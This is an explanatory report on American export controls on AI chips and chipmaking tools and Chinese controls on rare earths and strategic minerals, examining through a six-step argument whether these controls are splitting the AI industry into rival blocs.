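# Export controls on AI chips and rare earths, and whether they create rival AI blocs

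## Chips, rare earths and the argument that controls create blocs

An export control is a rule that forbids sending listed goods, software or technology abroad without a government licence. Since October 2022, the United States has used these controls to keep advanced artificial-intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them away from China. China began to require export licences for certain minerals in 2023 and added seven rare earths in April 2025. Carmakers, chipmakers and arms makers need small amounts of these metals and can get little of them outside China. In October 2025, the two governments agreed in Busan, South Korea, to suspend some of these measures, but the core of each system stayed in force.

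Many analysts think the two sets of controls reinforce each other and are splitting the world's AI industry into an American bloc and a Chinese one. Their argument depends on a chain of claims, some much weaker than others.

### Who makes an AI chip

Training or running an AI model consists mostly of multiplying very large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor does a few of these multiplications at a time, while an AI chip, such as Nvidia's H200 or Huawei's Ascend, does thousands. The industry calls the computing power available for this work "compute".

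No country makes AI chips alone. Nvidia, an American company, is the largest designer but owns no chip factory. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates its chips, and those of most other leading designers, by printing circuit patterns onto silicon wafers layer by layer, a step called lithography. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to print the finest patterns. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked right beside it and supplies data fast enough that it doesn't sit idle much of the time. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory. China has companies at most of these stages. Huawei designs chips, CXMT makes memory, and SMIC fabricates chips, though without ASML's best machines.

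Alvin Camba, a researcher on economic statecraft, estimates in *The Burn and the Choke* (2026) that American and allied firms account for roughly 90 percent of chipmaking equipment and about 92 percent of the value of the whole supply chain. Those figures depend heavily on the allies. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, the technology consultant Paul Triolo notes that most manufacturing happens in Asia, with logic chips coming from Taiwan, South Korea and lately Japan. Washington can stop an American company from selling to China, but to stop a Dutch or Taiwanese one it needs either that government's cooperation or a legal claim over foreign goods made with American technology. It has used both. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, a 2026 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Commerce Department asserted authority over ASML's lithography machines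 until the Dutch government introduced comparable controls.

### From rare-earth ore to magnet

Rare earths are seventeen metallic elements: scandium, yttrium and the fifteen lanthanides. They are fairly common in the Earth's crust, but they occur mixed together, and few deposits are rich enough to mine. Permanent magnets account for about 95 percent of rare-earth consumption by value, according to *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, an April 2026 analysis by the International Energy Agency. The strongest common type combines neodymium and praseodymium with iron and boron. These magnets are used in electric cars, wind turbines, weapons and data centres.

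Neodymium and praseodymium are light rare earths. Manufacturers often add a little dysprosium or terbium, which are heavy rare earths, so that the magnet keeps its strength in a hot motor. The heavy elements are scarcer, and certain clays, many in southern China, hold unusually high concentrations of them. In 2025 cerium oxide cost $1.71 per kilogram and neodymium oxide $73, according to the US Geological Survey's *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026). Dysprosium oxide cost $239 per kilogram and terbium oxide $1,010, according to *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (Johnston, 2026).

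Sources differ on which rare earths are light and which are heavy. The IEA classifies all seven elements that China put under export controls in April 2025 as heavy, but the Geological Survey's list of heavy elements omits samarium, gadolinium and scandium.

Rare-earth magnet production starts at a mine, which crushes the ore and concentrates the useful minerals. A separation plant splits the mixed concentrate into oxides of single elements, and other plants turn the oxides into metals and alloys. A magnet maker then presses alloy powder into shape and bakes it, a process called sintering. Separation is the main technical challenge because the elements are chemically so alike. In the usual method, solvent extraction, the plant dissolves the concentrate and mixes it with an organic liquid that takes up one element slightly more readily than its neighbour in the periodic table. Each pass separates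 the elements only slightly, so the plant repeats the process through long rows of tanks.

This is why a country with its own rare-earth mine can still depend on China. The Mountain Pass mine in California supplied around 15 percent of the world's rare-earth oxide by 2020, but most of its concentrate went to China for processing (Klimek, Baum and colleagues, 2025, *Systemic Trade Risk Suppresses Comparative Advantage in Rare Earth Dependent Industries*). American mines produced 51,000 of the world's 390,000 tons in 2025. According to Johnston, no American company produced heavy rare earths in sustained commercial quantities that year, and all the terbium compounds and metals the United States imported from 2021 to 2024 came from China. A country that separates its own oxides still has to make metal, alloy and magnets from them, and the IEA considers magnet-making the main bottleneck for anyone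 trying to do without China. China made about half of the world's sintered magnets in 2005 and 94 percent in 2024.

China's share of rare-earth refining has fallen slightly. The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) puts the top supplier's share at 85 percent in 2025, down from over 90 percent in 2023, because of new American projects and higher output in Malaysia. The size of the drop is uncertain, since the IEA still gives "over 90%" elsewhere in the same year's outlook. For the heavy elements, the East Asian Institute (2025), a research centre at the National University of Singapore, puts China's share above 90 percent, and higher still in processing. Lynas, an Australian company with a refinery in Malaysia, described itself in 2026 as the only commercial producer of separated samarium, terbium and dysprosium outside China, according to Metalnomist's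 *Lynas samarium oxide output marks another step* (2026).

Gallium, germanium and antimony are not rare earths, though news reports often group them with rare earths because China restricts all of them. The IEA classes the three as "strategic minor minerals". Gallium is used in specialised semiconductors for radar, lasers and telecommunications. Producers recover it mainly while processing bauxite, the ore of aluminium, and Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*, estimates world output at only 900 tons in 2025. Germanium is recovered from zinc ores and coal and used in optical fibre and infrared lenses. There is no reliable world total for germanium because most producers do not publish their output, as Tolcin (2026) explains in *Germanium*. The supply of such by-products responds slowly to price, since no aluminium company will process more bauxite just because gallium has become expensive. Antimony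 is used in flame retardants, lead-acid batteries and ammunition, and China has real competitors in mining it. Klochko (2026), in *Antimony*, estimates that Russia and Tajikistan together mined 54,000 tons in 2025, against China's 40,000.

| Material and stage | China's share of world output | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rare earths, mining | about 69% | 2025 | Johnston |
| Magnet rare earths, mining | 60% | 2024 | IEA |
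| Magnet rare earths, refining | 91% | 2024 | IEA |
| Sintered permanent magnets | 94% | 2024 | IEA |
| Gallium, primary production | 99% | 2025 | Schnebele |
| Antimony, mining | about 36% | 2025 | Klochko |
| Germanium, refining | largest producer, share unknown | 2025 | Tolcin |

The two mining figures for rare earths differ because the higher one covers all the rare earths, including cheap ones such as cerium, while the lower one covers only the four used in magnets.

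### Chokepoints and weaponized interdependence

A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain that one country or a few firms control and that others cannot soon replace. A large market share alone does not create one, because buyers can switch suppliers if a competitor can expand within months. The withheld good does not have to be expensive. A carmaker cannot finish a car without its rare-earth magnets, yet the IEA estimates that rare earths make up less than 1 percent of a car's value and that tripling their price would add just 0.1 percent to the cost of the car.

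The best-known theory of how such positions turn into political power comes from *Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019). It argues that lopsided economic relationships can last and give one side power over the other. Liberal scholars of globalization had mostly argued that trade makes countries depend on one another, so that coercion hurts both sides, and that lopsided relationships even out with time. An economic network consists of nodes, such as banks or factories, and the ties between them. Newcomers tend to attach themselves to the nodes that already have the most ties, because a service with many users is worth more to each of them and a firm at the centre learns faster. A few hubs end up carrying most of the traffic, and anyone who abandons them while others stay is badly hurt.

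Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based cooperative through which banks send each other payment instructions. A group of banks set it up in the 1970s to replace the telex. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977, and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries did by 2016. Although nobody designed it as a weapon, a government with authority over a hub like this can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut an adversary off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, summarizes weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

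Besides its position in the supply chain, a government needs laws and agencies that let it control the hub. When the hubs are in several countries, as they are for chips, those countries have to act together, which is why Dutch consent mattered so much. China, for example, dominated rare-earth refining long before it had a modern licensing system to exploit that dominance. CSIS dates China's Export Control Law, which borrows heavily from the American model, to 2020, and the country's first licensing rules for specific raw materials to 2023.

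The theory may not fit rare earths well. Farrell and Newman exempt markets such as oil, which have too many sellers for anyone to hold a single point of control. That exemption does not cover rare earths, which have very few refiners. But China's power over them looks more like the older, simpler power of being the only seller of something a buyer needs than like control of a network hub, and Farrell and Newman distinguish the two. A country can escape a dominant seller by paying for a refinery, whereas a bank that leaves SWIFT gains nothing unless the banks it deals with leave too. By this reasoning, American leverage should last longer wherever chips come with software and habits that many users share, and Chinese leverage should fade as refineries open.

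The theory is vaguer about what the targets will do. They may withdraw from the network, build alternatives or retaliate through hubs they control. Farrell and Newman note that the Chinese government seems to have rethought its whole reliance on foreign chips after the United States cut the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE off from American parts in 2018. They warn that "global supply chains may unravel", but they do not predict that two blocs will form, so that claim needs a separate argument.

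### The argument in six steps

Put in order, the case that export controls create rival AI blocs runs as follows.

1. Each side can withhold something that the other cannot soon replace.
2. When one side uses that power, it provokes the other into using its own.
3. The withholding does real damage.
4. The injured side builds substitutes instead of yielding.
5. The substitutes are incompatible with what they replace.
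6. Other countries must therefore choose one side's technology or the other's.

The market shares largely establish the first step, though there is disagreement over "soon". Camba thinks Chinese leverage is strongest on the day Beijing first uses it, because the price spike that follows makes rival mines and refineries worth building. He concedes that this happens much faster for light rare earths than for dysprosium and terbium.

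China's April 2025 controls on rare earths came straight after a steep rise in American tariffs. CSIS treats them as a response to the tariffs, though the timing alone does not prove this. Triolo blames the cumulative effect of American chip controls, while also saying that Beijing had been preparing its licensing regime since 2022. If the tariffs prompted the rare earth controls, looser chip controls alone would not have kept China's magnet exports going.

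The harm from rare earth controls is easier to see than the harm from chip controls. A car factory without magnets stops production. A Chinese laboratory with too few chips trains a smaller model, or trains it later, and nobody can observe the model it would otherwise have built. Estimates of harm from the chip controls therefore depend on assumptions about what would have happened without them, and people who disagree about the controls tend to disagree about those assumptions.

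Experts disagree most about the fourth step. Besides finding substitutes, a country hurt by export controls can give way, buy through smugglers, or trade concessions, as the United States and China did at Busan. Triolo argues that the American controls have already produced rapid Chinese substitution and a stronger Chinese chip industry. Camba expects the reverse, because Chinese companies that keep buying permitted American chips help fund the next generation of those chips, and so stay behind. Both incentives exist, and which is stronger is an empirical question.

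Klimek and colleagues mapped trade in 168 groups of products connected with rare earths and tested whether a country's dependence in 2008–2011 predicted how its export strength changed in 2020–2023. Countries that relied heavily on imports across all these products tended to become stronger exporters later, as one would expect if dependence pushes them to build their own industry. But for inputs such as magnets, greater exposure to politically unstable suppliers, direct and indirect, went along with weaker export growth. So dependence can encourage substitution or hinder it, and the hindrance appears in the middle of the supply chain, where China is strongest. The data end in 2023, before the controls on rare earths began, so the findings are only a guide to general tendencies.

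Chips and rare earths differ on the fifth step. Dysprosium oxide from Malaysia is the same substance as dysprosium oxide from Jiangxi, and a motor designer can use either if it is pure enough, so completely replacing Chinese rare earths would create no technical barrier. Programmers, however, write and tune software for a particular family of chips, and moving it to another takes work. If export controls lead to incompatible systems, the incompatibility therefore has to arise in chips, software and models. The mineral controls can contribute only indirectly, by prolonging the dispute.

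The sixth step depends on the fifth, because a government that can run American and Chinese systems side by side does not need to choose between them unless the United States or China forces it to.

The argument as a whole is weaker than any single step because each step depends on the ones before it. Someone who gives each step a four in five chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the full chain about a one in four chance. This estimate covers only blocs created by export controls. Data laws, bans on government purchases or distrust could split AI into two camps even without export controls.

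### What would count as a bloc

In a strict sense, an AI bloc is a group of countries that meets three tests. Its members rely on the same suppliers for chips, models and the main inputs to both. Their systems are incompatible with the rival group's, so switching would mean rebuilding a great deal. And they exclude the rival group from their markets and supply chains.

Diversification falls well short of this. A company diversifies when it adds a supplier and keeps the old one, as a carmaker does when it orders some magnets from Japan but still buys the rest from China. This creates more ties between countries, and most of the IEA's recommendations for rare earths are of this kind.

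In a partial decoupling, two countries stop trading certain goods but still trade many others. Camba considers it one of three possible futures, in which Western companies keep control of design software, manufacturing standards and most of the world's compute, while China relies on mid-range chips and older tools. American policy in late 2025 already fit this description, since Washington withheld the newest chips but agreed to let selected Chinese customers buy the older H200.

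Japan passes one test of membership in an American AI bloc and fails the others. It is a close American ally and its AI industry runs mainly on American chips, so it shares the American group's suppliers. It fails on incompatibility because Japanese companies can use those same chips to run Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify for free. It also fails on exclusion because it buys rare earths and specialty metals from China and processes them for American carmakers, chipmakers and arms makers. If Japan belonged to a closed American bloc, it would not have been receiving these materials from China. In January 2026 China imposed export controls aimed at Japan, and its rare-earth shipments there fell by 78 percent over the next two months, according to CSIS. If the restrictions lasted, Japan could lose access to Chinese supply without having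 chosen to give it up.

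## What the US chip controls restrict

American law requires a licence to sell AI chips to China rather than banning the sales outright. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, decides whether to grant the licence. BIS announces in advance how it will treat each kind of application. Applicants should expect a refusal under a "presumption of denial", while under "case-by-case review" officials weigh the particular sale and may still refuse it. When newspapers report that the US government has banned or unbanned a chip, it has often only moved the chip from one of these policies to the other.

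The rules also sort countries into groups. China is in Country Group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS usually treats Macau the same way.

### How BIS measures a chip

A rule that named the H100 would fail as soon as Nvidia sold the same chip under another name, so BIS defines controlled chips by what they can do. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

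$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, which is most of the work in multiplying large tables of numbers. The formula doubles MacTOPS because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately. Their data sheets already include the doubling, so in practice TPP is the advertised speed in trillions of operations per second times the bit length, the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles.

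Chips work faster on shorter numbers. The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800 in both cases. When a chip's TPP varies with the length of the numbers, BIS uses the highest value. It ignores the doubled speeds that manufacturers advertise for tables in which half the entries are zero.

The second measure is performance density:

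$$\text{performance density} = \frac{\text{TPP}}{\text{die area in mm}^2}$$

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and BIS counts only the area that uses modern, three-dimensional transistors. Since October 2023, these thresholds have applied to chips that manufacturers design or market for data centres:

| Control | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 4,800 or more | any |
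| Licence | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Notice to BIS before shipping | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Notice to BIS before shipping | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

### From the H100 to the H20

The original version, from October 2022, required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip scored at least 4,800 on the measure BIS later named TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. It had no density test. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training AI models, scored 4,992 and had 600 GB/s links, so BIS had evidently set both thresholds to cover it.

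The condition on links made sense because training a large model takes thousands of chips, which split up the calculation and constantly exchange results. With slow links, they spend more time waiting. But a chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid the rule by making a chip that failed either one. Nvidia kept the H100's arithmetic speed for AI work, cut its links from 900 to 400 GB/s, and sold the result in China as the H800.

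| Chip | TPP | Links (GB/s) | Performance density | Licence under 2022 rule | Licence under 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | yes | yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | yes | yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | no | yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | no | no |

The slower links were a modest handicap because programmers can arrange the work so that chips calculate while data is still on its way. The Chinese developer DeepSeek did this when it trained its V3 model on H800s in 2024. BIS had already dropped the condition on links in October 2023, after which the H800 needed the same licence as the H100.

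BIS added the density test to stop a different manoeuvre, in which a designer splits a chip into smaller pieces and sells them separately, to be wired together again in China. If an H100 were cut into four equal pieces, each would have a TPP of about 3,950, under the 4,800 line. Each would still need a licence, because performance and area would shrink by the same factor, leaving the density at 19.4.

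Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the new thresholds. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below the 2,400 limit. Its die is about 814 square millimetres, the same size as the H100's, but much of the arithmetic circuitry is switched off, which lowers its performance density to 2.9. With the same TPP, a die smaller than 740 square millimetres would have exceeded the 3.2 limit.

The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's TPP, which makes it a poor chip for training. But neither measure accounts for memory, and the H20 can read its memory at 4,000 GB/s, compared with 3,350 GB/s for the H100. Memory speed matters when a model is in use, because a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each word of an answer, and the reading often takes longer than the arithmetic. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it now needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip with similar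 memory or link speeds. That summer the Trump administration reversed itself and said it would grant the licences.

### Chips made outside the United States

BIS applies its controls to chips made at TSMC through the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims jurisdiction over foreign goods made with American technology. The rule has two parts, the first of which concerns how the good was made. A good meets this test if the factory worked directly from certain American technology or software, or if the factory's essential equipment is itself a product of that technology or software. Practically every advanced chip meets it, because TSMC, Samsung and even China's SMIC use machines from American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. The second part concerns where the good is going or who will receive it.

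BIS used a version of this rule in 2020 to cut Huawei off from TSMC. In October 2022 it wrote another for AI chips, covering anyone in China who wanted a chip above the thresholds. BIS has since extended the rule worldwide and kept that reach in its latest revision, according to a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Taiwanese-made chip on its way from Taiwan to Germany is therefore already under American jurisdiction, and the US government can attach conditions to what happens to it next, although not every buyer needs a licence.

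A manufacturer like TSMC also has to know what it is making, but the company that sends it a design may be fronting for someone else. In 2024 investigators found TSMC-made dies inside Huawei's Ascend processors, although Huawei had been unable to order from TSMC for four years. BIS responded in January 2025 by telling factories to presume that any advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip. The exceptions are chips whose designer is on an approved list and chips too simple to be AI chips, which in most cases means fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in the H100. In November 2026 BIS narrowed these exceptions for designers from countries that need a licence for AI chips.

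### Listed companies and their affiliates

BIS also restricts customers by name. Suppliers need a licence to sell to a company on its Entity List, even for goods that other companies in the same country can buy without one. This requirement often covers everything under US jurisdiction, including ordinary items that are not on any technical control list. Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019 and SMIC since 2020.

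For most of the list's history, a restriction on a parent company did not automatically cover its subsidiaries. A listed company could set up a new firm and buy through it until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) noticed and listed the new firm too. The affiliates rule of September 2025 was meant to end this. Under the rule, the restrictions apply automatically to any company at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies (BIS, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2025). If one listed company holds 30 percent of a firm and another holds 20 percent, the rule covers the firm.

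The restriction also passes down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns half of a second firm, and the second owns half of a third, sales to the third also require a licence, even though the listed company indirectly owns only a quarter of it. A seller therefore has to trace its customer's shareholders, and their shareholders, in a country where such records can be hard to get.

The rule was in force for about six weeks. Under the trade truce the two governments reached at Busan, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for one year from 10 November 2025. As that year ran out, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. Under the original suspension, the rule returns automatically afterwards, so Washington has to act again if it wants to prevent that. Adding two months instead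 of another year leaves both sides little time to plan.

BIS estimated that the one-year suspension would spare companies 245 licence applications. That number probably greatly understates the rule's effect, because a seller who cannot establish who owns a customer is more likely to drop the customer than to apply for a licence.

### Chipmaking machines and memory

BIS also restricts the means of making advanced chips, because limits on finished chips would achieve little if China could make equally good ones. Since October 2022, suppliers have needed a licence to send anything under American jurisdiction, even ordinary spare parts, to a Chinese factory that they know makes advanced chips. For processors, "advanced" means roughly the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or newer, and memory chips have equivalent thresholds. American citizens and residents also need a licence to help such a factory,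 a requirement that led American engineers to leave Chinese plants within days in 2022.

Some chipmaking machines need a licence for export to any factory in China, and the United States depends on its allies to restrict them. Japan introduced controls on 23 kinds of equipment in July 2023. The Dutch government had never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, and that September it began requiring licences for the best older machines, which use deep ultraviolet light and print through a film of water. These can still produce fairly advanced chips through repeated exposures, but at higher cost and with more defects.

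In December 2024 BIS added 24 types of equipment and about 140 companies to its lists and extended the foreign direct product rule to machines made abroad. It exempted Japan, the Netherlands and about thirty other countries from the new machine rule, in effect trusting them to run comparable controls. Their controls do not fully match the American rules. ASML can still sell some deep ultraviolet machines in China and service those already there, and the next round of American legislation targets these sales and services.

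The same package covered high-bandwidth memory (HBM). BIS requires an export licence for HBM stacks with a bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. Every type of HBM then in production exceeded that limit. Samsung and SK Hynix make their HBM with American equipment, so the foreign direct product rule covers it.

The BIS control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) doesn't cover memory packaged with a processor, because BIS judges the combined product as a processor. Nvidia could therefore keep shipping the H20, which carries 96 gigabytes of HBM, after Huawei was barred from buying the same memory by itself. The control affects Chinese chip designers most, because they have to buy the memory separately.

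### The H200 rule of January 2026

The H200 has the same processor as the H100 and faster memory, at 4,800 GB/s. Its TPP is more than three times the licence threshold and nearly seven times that of the H20. Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would deny licences to export the H200 to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and total memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s. The rule lists the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so this limit, too, closely fits a particular product. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, well above the limit.

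An exporter has to meet a long list of conditions to qualify:

- The total TPP of the product sent to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the total shipped to customers in the United States since the product's launch. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s to American customers, it could send China at most half a million.
- The sale may not delay any American order for advanced chips or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers.
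- The buyer has to screen its own customers, keep military and intelligence users off the chips, and describe its physical security. The exporter gives BIS a list of remote users from China and seven other places.
- A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass on the parameters of models trained on them to anyone the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.
- An independent American laboratory has to test a sample from every shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips are no faster than the application claims.

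The screening conditions are the hardest to enforce. BIS can count shipments and test chips before export, but after delivery it relies on Chinese data centres to deny the Chinese military access, even though the military has legal means to demand it.

The new policy applies only to chips shipped from the United States. Shipments straight from Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial. Because of this restriction and the laboratory test, an H200 made in Taiwan has to enter the United States before it can go to China, and it is subject to a tariff on entry. President Trump imposed the 25 percent tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips, including the H200, by proclamation on 14 January 2026, the day before the licensing rule took effect. Chips for American data centres are exempt. The arrangement gives the Treasury a quarter of the declared value of each chip bound for China without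 formally taxing exports, which the US Constitution forbids.

BIS also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations outside China. A Chinese internet company therefore had some chance of getting a licence to install H200s in Shenzhen but little chance of getting one for its own data centre in Malaysia, though it could rent the chips there from someone else.

### Remote access and the November 2026 rule

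Renting chips abroad was legal because BIS had long held that it involved no export. The chips stay where they are while the customer sends in data and receives results. BIS took this position in a 2009 advisory opinion and repeated it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer that could not import a cluster of Nvidia chips could therefore rent one in Johor or Jakarta.

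An interim rule in force since 19 November 2026 blocks much of this remote access to chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted shipments of the chips themselves and did not classify renting them out as an export. Under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), anyone who ships an advanced chip, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to a company with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another D:5 country. BIS reviews these applications case by case.

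"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate. At about 15,800 each, that is

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ H200s,}$$

or 95 of the usual eight-chip servers. With B200s, the operator reaches the threshold at about 333 chips. DeepSeek reported that V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, whose arithmetic speed is the same as the H200's. At that rate 760 chips would need about five months. A Chinese customer that stays under the limit can thus still train a model that was near the frontier in late 2024, but not one comparable to the best of 2026, for which developers use clusters a hundred times larger or more.

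Splitting a cluster across sites does not necessarily avoid the need for a licence. Morrison Foerster explain that BIS adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres, those that share resources and balance their workloads as a single system. Suppose an operator rents a Chinese company 500 H200s at each of two sites. Each site provides 7.9 million TPP and needs no licence on its own, but if the two are linked, the operator needs a licence for the combined 15.8 million.

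An operator that bought its chips for other customers also needs a licence if it later switches them to a Chinese one, even if it had no part in the original export. Operators already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of what BIS now asserts about the legality of these earlier arrangements contestable, which understates the case against those assertions given the opinions of 2009 and 2014.

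BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or product to show a user, because it judged that they do not pose the same threat. The same chips can run a recommender system and then train a language model later the same day. An operator who relies on the exemption will therefore have to know what its customer is running, but cloud companies usually promise not to look at what their customers run.

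The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the end customer is, because BIS considers the risk of smuggling there unusually high. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. Commerce can add countries to the list, and it threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower standing in the export control system. At the same time, BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing plan from the last days of the Biden administration that it had never enforced. The repeal also removed a control on the parameters of advanced AI models.

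The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attributes the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the term that a presidential order now prescribes for AI in federal documents.) A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. BIS may not be keen on a rule it publicly attributes to others, and it will decide the licences.

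### The military purpose and the moving line

BIS justifies the November rule on military grounds. It argues that anyone with this much computing power can train and run models that help develop weapons of mass destruction and better conventional weapons, or that support cyber-espionage, sabotage, disinformation and the theft of algorithms. The January rule rests partly on the same concern, since it bars military users. China's government rejects this rationale and has said since 2022 that the US stretches the idea of national security to hold back Chinese industry.

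A common objection is that the restrictions keep changing in ways that don't track military danger. In April 2025 the government considered the H20 too sensitive to sell to China without a licence. Nine months later BIS was willing to consider exports of the H200, which has nearly seven times the TPP. Progress in chips does not explain the change, because Nvidia was already shipping its newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, when the government stopped H20 sales. Several of the January conditions are also unrelated to what the Chinese army could do with an H200, such as the one meant to ensure that American cloud companies get their orders on time.

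Defenders of the controls can reply that a fixed threshold would be worse. Nvidia redesigned its chips around each threshold within months, so a rule that never changed would soon have controlled nothing of value. The danger may also depend on the size of the American lead. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, argued in September 2022 that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in the most important technologies. If the aim is to keep a lead, the threshold has to rise as American chips improve, and selling a chip one generation behind can be consistent with that aim.

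This reply explains the 2023 rewrite of the rules better than it explains the reversals of 2025 and 2026. It is also a partial concession to the Chinese complaint, because a policy of keeping the largest possible lead in a general-purpose technology restrains civilian industry as well as the military. Morrison Foerster, a law firm with no stake in either government's account, says the controls have aimed since 2022 to limit what Chinese companies can do with frontier AI for both military and civilian purposes. It also sees a clear long-term trend towards tighter control, despite the "fits and starts". A Chinese company choosing between Nvidia's chips and Huawei's has to allow for both tighter controls and further reversals.

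### Bills before Congress

Congress may soon write some of these limits into law. The House and Senate drafts of the annual defence bill, released on 8 December 2026, both contain the same text from three export control bills, according to Stan (2026), in *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act*. As of 9 December, neither chamber had voted on the bill.

The MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment, would give allies 150 days to align their controls with the American ones, after which the United States would apply its own rules to their companies' machines. Servicing equipment in Chinese chip factories would require a licence. Factories in China that belong to non-Chinese companies would be exempt, and the provisions would expire after five years. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under Biden, said this version was softened but would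 still stop sales of several critical tools that China can buy today (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The Dutch government objects to the bill's reach beyond American borders, and the day after the drafts appeared, its trade minister flew to Washington to lobby against it.

The AI Overwatch Act would order Commerce to refuse licences for the most powerful chips, which McGuire takes to mean an 18-month ban on Blackwell chips. BIS already presumes it will refuse those licences, but a president can drop such a presumption as part of a trade deal, as Trump did with the H200. The Act would make refusal a legal requirement that a president could not drop. The H200, which is a generation older than Blackwell, would apparently stay under the January rule. McGuire also expects the legislation to make Commerce require licences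 for remote access to AI chips, which would give the November policy a firmer legal basis.

The Chip Security Act is meant to curb smuggling. Within a year, the Commerce Department would have to start requiring proof, such as audits or location checks, that chips sold abroad had stayed where they were supposed to be.

All three bills had been in Congress for months. They gained support after senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about whether the company's chips had reached China through Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore that denies wrongdoing. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) describes Congress as on track to pass them within days. Measures in the defence bill can still be dropped, however. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded Congress to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that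 year's bill.

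## What China's mineral controls restrict

China's controls also work mainly through licences. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), whose role is roughly that of BIS in Washington, decides which goods need a licence, rules on applications and keeps a blacklist of foreign companies. It controls "dual-use items", meaning goods, technologies and services with civilian uses that could also serve a military or add to its potential. Heavy rare earths easily fit that definition because the same kind of magnet made with them can help drive an electric car or steer a missile.

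### The law behind the licences

The legal basis for the controls is the *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), passed by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, and in force since 1 December 2020. *China Issues New Export Control Law and Related Policies* (2020), an INSIGHTi note from the US Congressional Research Service, describes the law as the result of a long-standing plan to bring the powers of separate ministries under one national framework. The first draft dates from June 2017, more than five years before the American chip controls.

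An exporter needs a licence for anything on China's control list. The authorities can also control an unlisted good for up to two years at a time, or ban sales of a listed good to a particular country or company. Even an uncontrolled good needs a licence if the exporter knows, or should know, that the sale may endanger national security. Chinese law also allows the government to punish people abroad who break its export rules, and to take countermeasures against any country that "abuses" export controls at China's expense.

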